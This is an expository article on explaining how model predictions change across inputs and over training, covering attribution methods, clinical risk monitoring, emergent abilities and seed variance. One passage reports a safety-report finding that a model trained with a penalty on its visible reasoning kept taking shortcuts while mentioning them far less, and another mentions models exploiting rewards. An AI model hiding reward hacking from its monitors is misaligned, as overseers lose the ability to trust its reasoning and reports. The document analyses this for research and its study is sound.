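# Explaining how a model's predictions change, over training and across inputs

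## What it means to explain a changing prediction

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a hospital patient's measurements, into a prediction, such as the probability that the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The prediction can change because new measurements change the input, or because further training changes the model's output for the same input. Explaining the change means identifying its causes and how much each contributed. Most research on explaining models instead focuses on one finished model and one input, and scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output.

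### Terms, and a small model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Write its output as $f(x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. Large language models have billions of parameters, but three are enough for an example. Let $x_1$ be a patient's heart rate and $x_2$ the level of lactate in the blood, both rescaled so that 0 is typical, and let the model compute

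$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b .$$

The score $z$ is a logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 50%, 2.2 gives 90% and −2.2 gives 10%. (A model that chooses among many classes has one logit for each, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.) With $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$ and $b = -2$, a patient with $x = (1, 0.5)$ has a logit of $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, and so a risk of 50%.

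Training sets the parameters. It needs a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse; a common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. If this patient did have sepsis, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, lists its slope with respect to each parameter. An update moves all the parameters a short way against that slope:

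$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L ,$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Here the gradient is $(-0.5, -0.25, -0.5)$, and with $\eta = 0.4$ the parameters become 1.2, 2.1 and −1.8. The same patient, with the same measurements, now has a logit of 0.45 and a risk of 61%. A real training run repeats such steps many thousands of times, usually on a batch of examples at once, and developers save copies of the parameters along the way. Each copy is a checkpoint.

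### Explaining one output of one model

Single-input attribution gives every input feature a score for its contribution to one output of one fixed model. Since the parameters $\theta$ do not change, the formulas usually omit them.

An obvious candidate for the score is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a simple case where it fails. Take $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives no credit to $x$, although $x$ is the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

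$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The baseline $x'$ is a neutral input, such as a black image. In the example, the baseline is 0, and the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

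The other standard tool, the Shapley value, comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on it. Begin with the model's average prediction, as if no feature of the input were known. Reveal the features one at a time, and note how far each one shifts the expected prediction. The shifts can depend on the order, so average them over every possible order:

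$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

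Integrated gradients measures how much of the output builds up through each feature as the whole input moves steadily away from the baseline. The Shapley value measures how much difference a feature makes, on average, when it is added to the features already known. The two results can differ. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path. A Shapley calculation from the same baseline gives each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until both features have their input values, and each feature is added second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

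Both methods already explain a difference, but they measure it from a baseline that represents the absence of information. This baseline is the same for every patient at every hour, and it may not match any state a patient was ever in.

### Two ways for a prediction to change

In the notation above, the change is either

$$f(x_1, \theta) - f(x_0, \theta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(x, \theta_1) - f(x, \theta_0) .$$

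On the left, the input changes from $x_0$ to $x_1$ while the model stays fixed. On the right, training changes the parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ for a fixed input, as in the step from 50% to 61%.

*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses sepsis to show why the reference matters. A predicted risk of 50% is good news for a patient who was at 90%, but may be very bad news for one who was at 10%. Suppose two patients in the small model now have identical readings, $x = (1, 0.5)$. One previously had readings of $(2, 1.1)$ and a risk of 90%, and the other had readings of $(0.8, -0.5)$ and a risk of 10%. The contributions to the logit are then as follows.

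| What the scores explain | Heart rate | Lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present 50%, against a typical patient | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| The fall from 90% to 50% | −1.0 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| The rise from 10% to 50% | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.2 |

The first row is the single-input attribution, and it is the same for both patients. Nothing in it distinguishes the recovery from the deterioration, nor does it reveal that lactate accounts for nearly all of the second patient's rise. (Simple subtraction works here because the logit is a weighted sum. Methods for dividing a change in less convenient models come later.)

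Real monitoring models usually take in a window of recent measurements, but a standard attribution can still fail to explain why the prediction changed. Kim and colleagues sketched a patient whose risk goes from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. A standard attribution at the last step picks out the features that make the risk high, but the clinician wants to know what lowered it. In their second sketch, the risk goes from 10% to 80% to 85%. All the readings at the last step are missing, so the system copies the previous ones forward. Standard methods give these copies high scores because models rely heavily on recent inputs, even though the last rise is a delayed effect of earlier, real readings. Both examples are invented and neither shows the output of an explanation method, but the mismatch between question and answer does not depend on the numbers.

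Explaining a change in a prediction can mean explaining a single difference or an entire curve. If a predicted risk rises from 50% to 90% and then returns to 50%, the net change is zero, but the rise and fall still need explaining. Liu, Zhang and Xie (2024), in *A Differential Geometric View and Explainability of GNN on Evolving Graphs*, took the second view for graph neural networks, models whose input is a network of nodes and links. They treat the predicted probabilities as moving along a smooth curve from the old graph's prediction to the new one's when links are added or removed.

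Order in time matters too. The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which features might be revealed, but the events of a hospital stay happen in only one order, and reversing them would turn a recovery into a deterioration. In training, order affects the model itself. Each update starts from the parameters that earlier updates produced, so swapping two batches of data will generally produce a different model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that data seen late in training has more influence on the result. A question such as "which examples were responsible for this behaviour?" is therefore ambiguous, because the answer for the run that actually took place differs from the answer if one imagines reshuffling the data and training again.

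The possible causes also differ. When the model is fixed, they are input features, links in a graph or periods of time. When only the parameters change, the input cannot have caused the change, and the candidates are the training examples, the updates and the individual parameters. Training data attribution deals with the examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines it as measuring how far a chosen behaviour would shift if one training example counted for more or less. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides a prediction's total change over training by example, parameter and step at once, but not by input feature. The same change can therefore have several complete breakdowns. In the small model, the logit's rise of 0.45 can be attributed entirely to one update, or entirely to one patient's record, or split into 0.20 through the heart-rate weight, 0.05 through the lactate weight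 and 0.20 through $b$.

### Why a model came to behave as it does

Some researchers think the history of training is worth explaining even for people who care only about the finished model. Naomi Saphra argued this in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), whose title criticizes methods that examine a model's final state and ignore how it got there. She draws an analogy to evolutionary biology, where the human tailbone makes more sense as a remnant than as a working part of the body. A network may likewise contain structures that served some purpose early in training but no longer do. Someone who examines only the finished model can easily mistake these structures for vital components.

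Saphra's best evidence comes from a problem in her own research. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently to new data. The team suspected that training runs were getting trapped in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. But the finished models fit another explanation equally well, that one cluster held slow runs that would have joined the better cluster with more training. Intermediate checkpoints helped distinguish the two explanations. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which supports the trapping explanation, though some others crossed to the better cluster.

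Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, turned this advice into a research programme for the whole field. They regard a trained model as a snapshot of a process, and they want researchers to ask "why did the model develop this behavior?" rather than why it gave a particular output for a particular input. Their main reason is that an account of the process can apply to every model the process produces, not just to one set of weights. They also expect this work to help researchers first predict a model's properties before training ends, then intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

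One of their cases concerns selective neurons, units that respond to one class of output. These looked like a promising way to interpret a network until Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that they harm performance. Ranadive and colleagues later identified them as a remnant of early training. The example is good, but it supports a slightly narrower claim than the slogan, because researchers found the harm first and then used the training history to explain it. Saphra similarly concedes that watching a model train cannot establish causes without experiments.

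The older question of why a model did X on input Y still matters. Biderman and colleagues grant that it has "some utility" for purposes such as product assurance, user satisfaction and compliance, but call it fundamentally limited as science. That slightly understates its value. A doctor deciding whether to act on an alarm has a fixed model and a particular patient, and an account of how the model learned about lactate two years ago will not help. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that shares several authors with the position paper, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge input attribution useful for triage, debugging and first audits. They also note that it does not reveal how a model processes the features it relies on, and that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Developmental work, in turn, needs checkpoints and training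 records that are hard for outsiders to obtain.

### Two lines of research

Research on changing predictions falls into two areas. In monitoring, the model is fixed and the input changes. *Explaining GNN over Evolving Graphs using Information Flow* (Liu, Zhang and Xie, 2021) set out the problem for graphs. *Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024) studied it for models used in industry to predict failures of turbine brake pads. Kim, Mun and colleagues applied it to patient care in *DeltaSHAP* (2025), which was followed by *Delta-XAI*. In November 2026, *DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux) extended Shapley values to survival forecasts that doctors revise as new results come in. In the study of training dynamics, the input is fixed and the model changes. This work has mostly scientific aims, and its subjects range from small networks learning arithmetic to language models. The two areas have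 little in common in purpose, but they share some mathematics. For example, Eichin and colleagues average the gradient of the output along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones for each update, which is the integrated gradients calculation with $\theta$ in place of $x$.

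## Stating the change to be explained

Before using any of these methods, a researcher has to say exactly which change the explanation must account for. Most such changes fit one formula:

$$\Delta = m(\text{end}) - m(\text{reference}), \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s\big(f(x_j,\theta),\, y_j\big).$$

Here $y_j$ is the true answer for input $x_j$, $s$ is a score for one prediction, such as its loss, and $m$ is the average score over $n$ examples. Setting $n = 1$ gives the case of a single patient. The formula does not specify the score, the examples or the reference for comparison. Training is also partly random, so it matters whether $\theta$ comes from one particular run or stands for any run of the same kind.

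### The scale of the output

Suppose a model's logit for the correct answer to a yes-or-no question rises from −4 to 4 over four stretches of training, increasing by 2 in each.

| Point in training | Logit | Probability | Loss | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | No |
| After stretch 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | No |
| After stretch 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | No |
| After stretch 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | Yes |
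| After stretch 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Yes |

In logits, each stretch contributes a quarter of the change. In probability, the two middle stretches contribute 0.76 of the 0.96 rise. In loss, the first stretch contributes nearly half of the improvement. In accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only when its probability exceeds 50%, the entire change happens in the third stretch.

Logits are convenient because contributions to them often add up, as in the small sepsis model. With many classes, though, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the difference between two logits is a safer measure than a single logit. Probability is the number a doctor reads. Training reduces loss, so loss is the natural choice for tracing a change to updates, but it gives great weight to confident mistakes. Accuracy suits decisions that depend on a threshold, such as whether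 an alarm rings, but it misses any progress short of that threshold.

A good average loss does not guarantee good behaviour. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes work by Elhady and colleagues on two models that had the same perplexity, a measure derived from average loss, but very different abilities on other tasks.

### Endpoints, references and groups

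Comparing a model's old and updated versions is enough to explain why the updated one rejects a loan application that the old one approved. Explaining the whole trajectory between them requires many checkpoints, but it reveals changes that later cancel out. It may also help with forecasting. Biderman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which partly trained checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a model would finally memorise.

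As with the two sepsis patients, the choice of reference can reverse the sign of a change during training. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% at the start of training, 90% after general training and 70% after fine-tuning, a further round of training for a narrower purpose. The final probability is 50 points higher than at the start of training but 20 points lower than just before fine-tuning. A third possible reference is a parallel run that differs in one ingredient, which is the best choice for measuring that ingredient's effect. For a hospital patient, the previous hour's readings are a sensible reference for explaining a new alarm, while the readings at admission are better for judging whether treatment is working.

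The choice of examples matters just as much. Explaining the prediction on a single example is appropriate for a complaint or a clinical decision about that case, but the prediction may fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Averaging over examples removes much of this noise, but it also cancels real changes in opposite directions. If half the logits rise by 2 and half fall by 2, the average does not change. An average can also make sudden changes look gradual. If ten equal-sized groups of examples each drop from a loss of 2 to 0 at different moments, the average falls in ten steps of 0.2. Kangaslahti and colleagues found sudden changes hidden in this way in language models by splitting the loss by type of example.

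Groups and rates lie between the single case and the overall average. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) works at this level, offering a framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs. Combining two measures can also help. Barez and colleagues describe work by Abahana and colleagues that sorts the transitions between successive checkpoints of models trained on human feedback. The model is exploiting the reward if the reward rises while human-judged quality falls, and it is collapsing if both fall. Averages over checkpoints miss some of these failures.

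### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the metric?

The choice of score is central to a long dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For three-digit addition, for example, Berti and colleagues quote accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

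Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the metric. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let the loss per token fall smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, for example as $L(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$. The probability of getting one token right is then $p = e^{-L(N)}$, which also changes smoothly. For an answer of $K$ tokens,

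$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^K, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx K(1-p) .$$

With five tokens, let $p$ rise from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each step removes half a wrong token on average, but accuracy goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33%, 59% and 100%, so the last step adds almost nine times as much as the first. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

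Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved gradually with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The jumps in another model family, LaMDA, disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. The researchers could also create jumps in image models by choosing a suitable threshold.

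Their conclusion, that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, is narrower than the title suggests. Their experiments compare finished models of different sizes, not one model at different times during training. But the algebra also applies to training, because it works for anything that makes $p$ rise smoothly.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 has one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They also note that some of the smooth curves use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks small. Both criticisms of the experiments are fair, but neither shows that anything changed suddenly inside the models. A stronger objection is that Wei and colleagues had already found a few tasks, including modular arithmetic, where scores jumped even with partial credit.

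Later work found sharp changes in continuous measures during training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested checkpoints of language models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve markedly once the training loss fell below a certain value. This is good evidence against a pure metric effect, but the tipping point is a value of the loss. Because loss usually falls more and more slowly, a bend that looks sharp when plotted against loss may cover a long stretch of training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Gu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues also review, mixed invented biographies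 with web text and found that the loss on held-out data changed sharply with model size and the share of biographies.

The strongest evidence against sharp transitions comes from Sun and Wang, who examined more than 5,700 models and found none on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling the models could smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes in different families, just as averaging over examples can. All-or-nothing metrics produce some jumps and exaggerate others, but they do not explain all of them. Krakauer and colleagues add that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish whether a model has reorganised internally, which requires evidence from inside the model.

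### When the measure and the behaviour come apart

A smooth, carefully measured quantity can still mislead if training changes how it relates to the behaviour of interest. Google found such a case while preparing Gemini 4 Argon, the model that Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally reached the reasoning the model writes before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning.

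The 61% fall looks like an improvement by itself. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Of these, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Even a perfect attribution of the 61% fall would therefore identify what made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but explain little about why it took them.

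In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The fall in mentions therefore probably came from the penalty on the reasoning, not from training in general. A better quantity to explain would be the rate of shortcuts in the solutions, with the share that the model reports measured separately.

### One run or a family of runs

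A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting parameters and the order of its data. An explanation may be about the run that took place or about all the runs that the same recipe could produce with different seeds.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. A curve drawn from one run per size can therefore look smooth or sudden depending on the seed.

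The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous loss, so they are not merely a threshold effect. The team also found a real capacity limit. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded. To study a larger language model, the team randomly reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and continued training on a mixture containing 10% exam questions. One cluster scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. This divide has more to do with format than with knowledge, and partial resets are only a stand-in for training large models from scratch.

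When runs fall into separate clusters, their average may not describe any of them. In a grammar experiment by the same team, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. If seven in ten runs scored 100% and the rest 0%, their average would also be 70%. Runs can also vary less. According to Barez and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues found that language models trained with different seeds generally gained abilities at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially.

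The same distinction makes it possible to state precisely the two meanings of asking which training examples were responsible for a behaviour. Write $F(D, r)$ for the final prediction after training on data $D$ with seed $r$. The effect of example $i$ is then either

$$F(D, r) - F(D \setminus \{i\}, r) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}_r\big[F(D, r) - F(D \setminus \{i\}, r)\big] .$$

The left side keeps the actual run's starting point and data order, while the right side averages over runs with new seeds. Suppose an example raises a logit by 1.0 if it comes in the last tenth of training and by 0.1 if it comes earlier. If it came in the last tenth of the actual run, its effect in that run was 1.0. Reshuffling puts it in the last tenth only one time in ten, so its average effect over the new runs is $0.1 \times 1.0 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$.

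An investigator tracing a deployed model's mistake needs the 1.0, which is the effect in the actual run, while a team deciding whether to keep the example for its next model needs the 0.19, which is the average over reshuffled runs, because it does not yet know where the example will fall in the training order. The gap can be wider still when runs cluster into successes and failures. Removing an example might reduce the share of successful runs from 70% to 60%, a modest average effect, even though a particular run may lose the ability completely or not change at all. Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often confuses the effect on a particular run with the average effect, although some estimators of influence assume reshuffling and others follow the actual run.

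### Matching questions to methods

| Question | What stays fixed | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Why has this patient's risk changed since the last reading? | The model | Attribution between two inputs, with the earlier one as the baseline |
| What drove the risk up and down during the whole stay? | The model | Attribution along the actual sequence of inputs |
| Why does the new version give a different prediction? | The input | Division of the difference among parameters or parts of the model |
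| When did the model gain this ability? | The test examples | Continuous scores at many checkpoints, split by example or group |
| What changed inside the model when it did? | The test examples | Comparison of internal mechanisms across checkpoints |
| Why did a trait become more common? | The definition of the trait | Analysis of the trait's rate, as in the framework from Apollo Research |
| Which examples shaped this model's prediction? | The actual run, including its data order | Influence estimates that follow the run's updates |
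| Which examples would matter in a new run? | The training recipe | Retraining with different data and seeds, or estimates of its average result |
| How likely is a new run to gain the ability? | The training recipe | Many runs, reported as a distribution |

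## Dividing a change between two inputs or two model versions

Once a researcher has stated a change, the next task is to divide it among its causes. For example, a person's pay is $f = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is the hours worked and $x_2$ is the hourly rate. If the person works 3 hours instead of 1 and the rate stays at 2, the input moves from (1, 2) to (3, 2) and the pay rises from 2 to 6. Integrated gradients can explain this rise of 4 in two ways that give different results.

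One way is to explain each amount separately and subtract. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients always gives each feature half of the product, so the scores are 1 and 1 at the start and 3 and 3 at the end, and each feature gets 2 of the change. The other way is to integrate directly from (1, 2) to (3, 2). The slope with respect to $x_1$ is 2 along this path, and $x_1$ increases by 2, so it gets 4. The rate, $x_2$, does not change, so it gets 0.

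| | Hours | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of 2, from a zero baseline | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pay of 6, from a zero baseline | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference between those scores | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Direct integration from (1, 2) to (3, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both answers are complete, so we need another criterion to choose between them. The direct answer of 4 and 0 measures how much each feature's change moved the pay. The answer of 2 and 2 measures how much more each feature now contributes to the pay being above zero. The rate does contribute more, because it now applies to three hours. That is reasonable to know, but it is a poor answer to why the pay went up. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) formally requires the dummy property, which means that a cause that did not change must get a share of zero. Subtraction with a zero baseline violates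 this property here because it gives the unchanged rate a share of 2.

The two answers agree when the output is a weighted sum, as in the small sepsis model, because each feature's effect does not depend on the others. In more complicated models, it helps to show changes in feature values next to changes in their scores. Wang's explanations for the turbine brake-pad models combined both with the change in the prediction. When a feature's score changes but its value does not, as with the hourly rate, this suggests that something else altered the feature's effect.

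### One function for two predictions

Many attribution methods were never designed to explain a difference, and some produce nonsense when a researcher subtracts their scores. Kim and colleagues solve this with a wrapper, a new function whose output is the change itself. Suppose a monitoring model $f$ takes in the latest $W$ time steps, for example the last 48 hours. For two times $T_1 < T_2$, the wrapper is

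$$g(X_{T_1-W+1:T_2}) = f(X_{T_2-W+1:T_2}) - f(X_{T_1-W+1:T_1}) .$$

The input to $g$ is the stretch of the patient's record that covers both windows. The two windows must overlap, so $T_2 - T_1$ must be smaller than $W$. Any method that can explain one output of one function can be applied to $g$, usually with little or no modification. If the model predicts several classes, the default is to explain the one whose probability rose most. A jump in the probability of respiratory failure matters to the doctor even if "normal" is still the patient's most likely state.

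For linear methods, explaining the wrapper $g$ gives the same result as explaining $f$ twice and subtracting. A method is linear if its scores for the difference between two functions equal the difference between its scores for each. Integrated gradients is linear because the slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes. Subtracting takes less computation, since a hospital can reuse the scores from 3 pm in every comparison that involves 3 pm.

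For the subtracted scores to add up to the change, the method must also be complete and use the same baseline both times. Suppose a risk rises from 50% to 90%, but the baseline prediction is 10% for the first explanation and 20% for the second. The scores then add up to 40 points and 70 points, so their difference accounts for only 30 points of the 40-point rise. This can happen in practice with methods that use an average prediction as the baseline. Nguyen and Guilloux, for example, score whole patient histories and then intervals within them against an expected forecast. If that expected forecast changes between two visits, the difference between the two explanations omits that change.

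GradSHAP, a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, has a related problem. Inside the wrapper, its baseline depends on which of the two windows is in use. Kim and colleagues therefore run GradSHAP twice on $f$ with the same baseline and subtract the results.

Subtraction fails badly for Dynamask, a nonlinear method that learns a mask over the input. Kim and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts deterioration in intensive care. They removed the 50 highest-scoring readings one at a time and added up how far the explained change moved. The total was 0.14 for subtracted scores and 11.72 for scores from the wrapper (both multiplied by 1,000). The wrapper made the method far better at finding influential readings, but the correlation between the sizes of the scores and the measured effects rose only from −0.19 to 0.04.

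The wrapper also leaves the choice of baseline open. Applied to the pay example with a baseline of zero, it gives −1 to each old value and +3 to each new one, which is the 2 and 2 again. Getting 4 and 0 requires starting from the earlier input. (SWING, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, takes its baselines from the patient's own recent history.)

### New readings, delayed effects and dropped readings

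When a window moves forward, new readings enter it, old ones leave, and the ones in between become older. Kim and colleagues proved that a linear and complete method with a fixed baseline divides any change into exactly these parts. Write $\varphi(X_{t,d} \mid T)$ for the score of feature $d$ at time $t$ in the explanation of the prediction at time $T$. Then

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\sum_{t=T_1+1}^{T_2}\sum_d \varphi(X_{t,d}\mid T_2)}_{\text{new readings}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=T_2-W+1}^{T_1}\sum_d \big[\varphi(X_{t,d}\mid T_2)-\varphi(X_{t,d}\mid T_1)\big]}_{\text{delayed effects}} - \underbrace{\sum_{t=T_1-W+1}^{T_2-W}\sum_d \varphi(X_{t,d}\mid T_1)}_{\text{dropped readings}} .$$

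The proof uses completeness, which means the scores at each time add up to that time's prediction minus the baseline prediction. Subtracting one sum from the other cancels the baseline prediction, and the remaining scores can be grouped by whether each reading is in the later window, the earlier window or both.

In a small invented example, a model uses three hourly lactate readings to compute a logit of 0.5 times the oldest, plus 2 times the middle one, plus the newest. The middle reading has the largest weight because, in this example, high lactate matters most an hour later. The readings in hours 1 to 4 are 2, 0, 1 and 2, so the logit is $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$ at hour 3 and $0 + 2 + 2 = 4$ at hour 4. With a baseline of zero, the rise of 2 divides as follows.

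| Part of the change | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| New reading (hour 4) | 1 × 2 | +2 |
| Delayed effect of hour 2 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 × 0 | 0 |
| Delayed effect of hour 3 | 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 | +1 |
| Dropped reading (hour 1) | −0.5 × 2 | −1 |
| Total | | +2 |

A doctor is most likely to misread the part of the change that comes from the dropped reading. The predicted risk can fall because an alarming measurement has become too old for the model to use, even though the patient has not improved. An explanation that covers only the new readings would leave out this cause.

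"Delayed effect" is a slightly misleading name for the middle term. A reading's score can change because the reading is an hour older, but it can also change because a new reading interacts with it. If a model multiplied heart rate by lactate, a new heart rate would immediately alter the score of an old lactate value. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* proposes a method that could help with part of this problem by separating each score into a part for the feature's content and a part for its position in time. The method has been applied to sepsis models built on GPT-2 and Mamba, two language-model designs.

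### Explaining a rise in clinical risk

Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) worked on this problem before the wrapper existed. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, they asked how to tell a doctor why a patient's predicted risk had gone up since the last visit. Dozens or hundreds of new results may have arrived since then, and for a very sick patient many of them are abnormal anyway.

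The simplest proposal, time restriction, computes ordinary scores for the current prediction, then sets the scores for results from before the last visit to zero. This limits the explanation to recent results, but it can still pick out a high heart rate that was just as high before the visit. Temporal integrated gradients addresses this by comparing the new results with the old ones. Its baseline keeps all results up to the last visit and replaces each later one with the patient's last result for the same test before the visit. If a patient's temperature was 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm, the baseline for explaining a rise in the prediction since a 1:30 pm visit is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1.

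Integrating between the two sequences also captures effects that a plain gradient misses where the slope is flat. The predicted risk may barely respond to a small change in temperature at 102°F, but the path from 98°F to 102°F passes through the region around 100.4°F, where a model may respond strongly to fever.

The baseline preserves the times of measurements because these carry information too. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so a model can learn to associate frequent testing with danger. Completeness here means that the scores add up to the difference between the current risk and the risk the model would have predicted if all the same tests had come back unchanged. That second risk may differ from the risk at the last visit. Suppose the risk was 20% at the last visit and is 40% now, but would have been 26% with the same tests and unchanged results. The method then divides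 14 percentage points among the results and leaves out the 6 points that come from the testing itself and the passage of time.

Hardt and colleagues tested the methods on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, using models that predicted death in hospital. They assumed a doctor had finished rounds 12 hours after admission, then recalculated the risk every two hours until hour 24. An alert went off if the risk had risen by at least half, to at least 20%. They chose patients with at least 40 new events, since a doctor could look through fewer by hand. An intensive-care doctor and two medical students then judged 40 alerts. For each alert, they saw each method's three top-ranked results, in random order, and assessed how strongly these indicated that the patient had deteriorated.

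The raters accepted 57% of the results that temporal integrated gradients chose, compared with 31% for time-restricted gradients and 24% for random choices. But odds ratios, a simple statistic that measures how strongly a range of values is associated with death across all patients, came close at 52%, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Temporal integrated gradients also came first in a second task, detecting acute kidney injury, where the definition of the condition determines which results are correct. Its top choice was right 55% of the time, but time-restricted odds ratios reached 53%, and time-restricted gradients, which did poorly in the first task, reached 52%.

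Comparing a patient's results with earlier ones can help explain a change in predicted risk. For one patient with presumed sepsis, the predicted risk rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. An odds-ratio method selected a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The oxygen level had already been 100%, probably because the patient was on a ventilator. Temporal integrated gradients selected low urine output and two blood pressures, and the raters accepted all three. The blood pressures, 55 and 74, were only somewhat low in absolute terms, but they had been normal for hours, at 72 and 95, so the drop was a warning for this patient.

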